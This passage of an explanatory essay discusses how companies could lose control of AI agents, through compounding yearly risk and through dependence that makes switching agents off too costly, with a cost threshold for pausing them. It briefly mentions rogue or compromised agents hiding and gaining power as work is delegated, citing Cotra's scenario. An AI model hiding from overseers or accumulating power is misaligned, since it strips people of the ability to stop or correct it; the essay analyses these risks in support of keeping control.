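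Even a small yearly risk adds up over decades. A 1% chance each year of permanently losing control would add up to about 40% over 50 years, but if the chance started at 1% and halved every year, the total would never exceed about 2%. The risk therefore has to keep falling while agents become more capable, though people don't need perfect control every year. Russell doubts that the industry is on course for this, and he cites Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who says it isn't clearly on track to solve the control problem.

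### Agents that nobody can afford to switch off

People can also lose control even when no agent hides or steals anything. A company might gradually hand its payments, orders and customer service to agents until it can't operate without them. It would know where every agent was and how to stop it, but stopping would cost too much. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay on modeling these risks, describes loss of control as more of an unfolding process, or even a vicious cycle, than a single moment. Staff who no longer do the work lose the skills they would need to take it back, which gives the company another reason to leave it to the agents.

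Suppose an alert might indicate a fault that would cost a company $2 million if its agents kept running. The company can investigate by stopping them for a day. If *D* is the cost of that day and *L* is the loss it would prevent, stopping pays when the probability of a real fault is greater than

*D* / *L*

When agents do a tenth of the work and employees can cover for them, a day's stop might cost $10,000. The company should then stop them if the probability is above 0.5%. When agents do nearly everything and the employees have left, the same stop might cost $1 million. The company would then wait until it was more than 50% sure, and would reasonably ignore warnings it once would have acted on.

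Better detection of rogue agents won't solve the problem of a company's dependence on AI, which would also make a rogue agent harder to remove. If one compromised agent shared credentials with a hundred essential ones, the company might have to stop them all to be sure of removing it. Cotra's scenario combines the two dangers, because the hidden agents gain power as the company delegates more of its work to AI.

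Slow adoption gives companies time to prepare for this, so Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is stronger here than against a rogue agent. But companies can adopt a technology slowly and still come to depend on it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which set out their original position, gives electricity and the internet as examples of normal technologies, and few companies could keep operating if they switched off either.

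Companies haven't generally reached that point with agents. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped important work for weeks in the summer. According to Hindustan Times, several US banks are restricting what their agents can access and reviewing how to stop them if they exceed their authority. A bank could check its plan by switching the agents off for a day and having employees do the work. The first attempt would probably be expensive, but the bank would get a realistic estimate of *D* while it could still hire and train people to reduce *D*.
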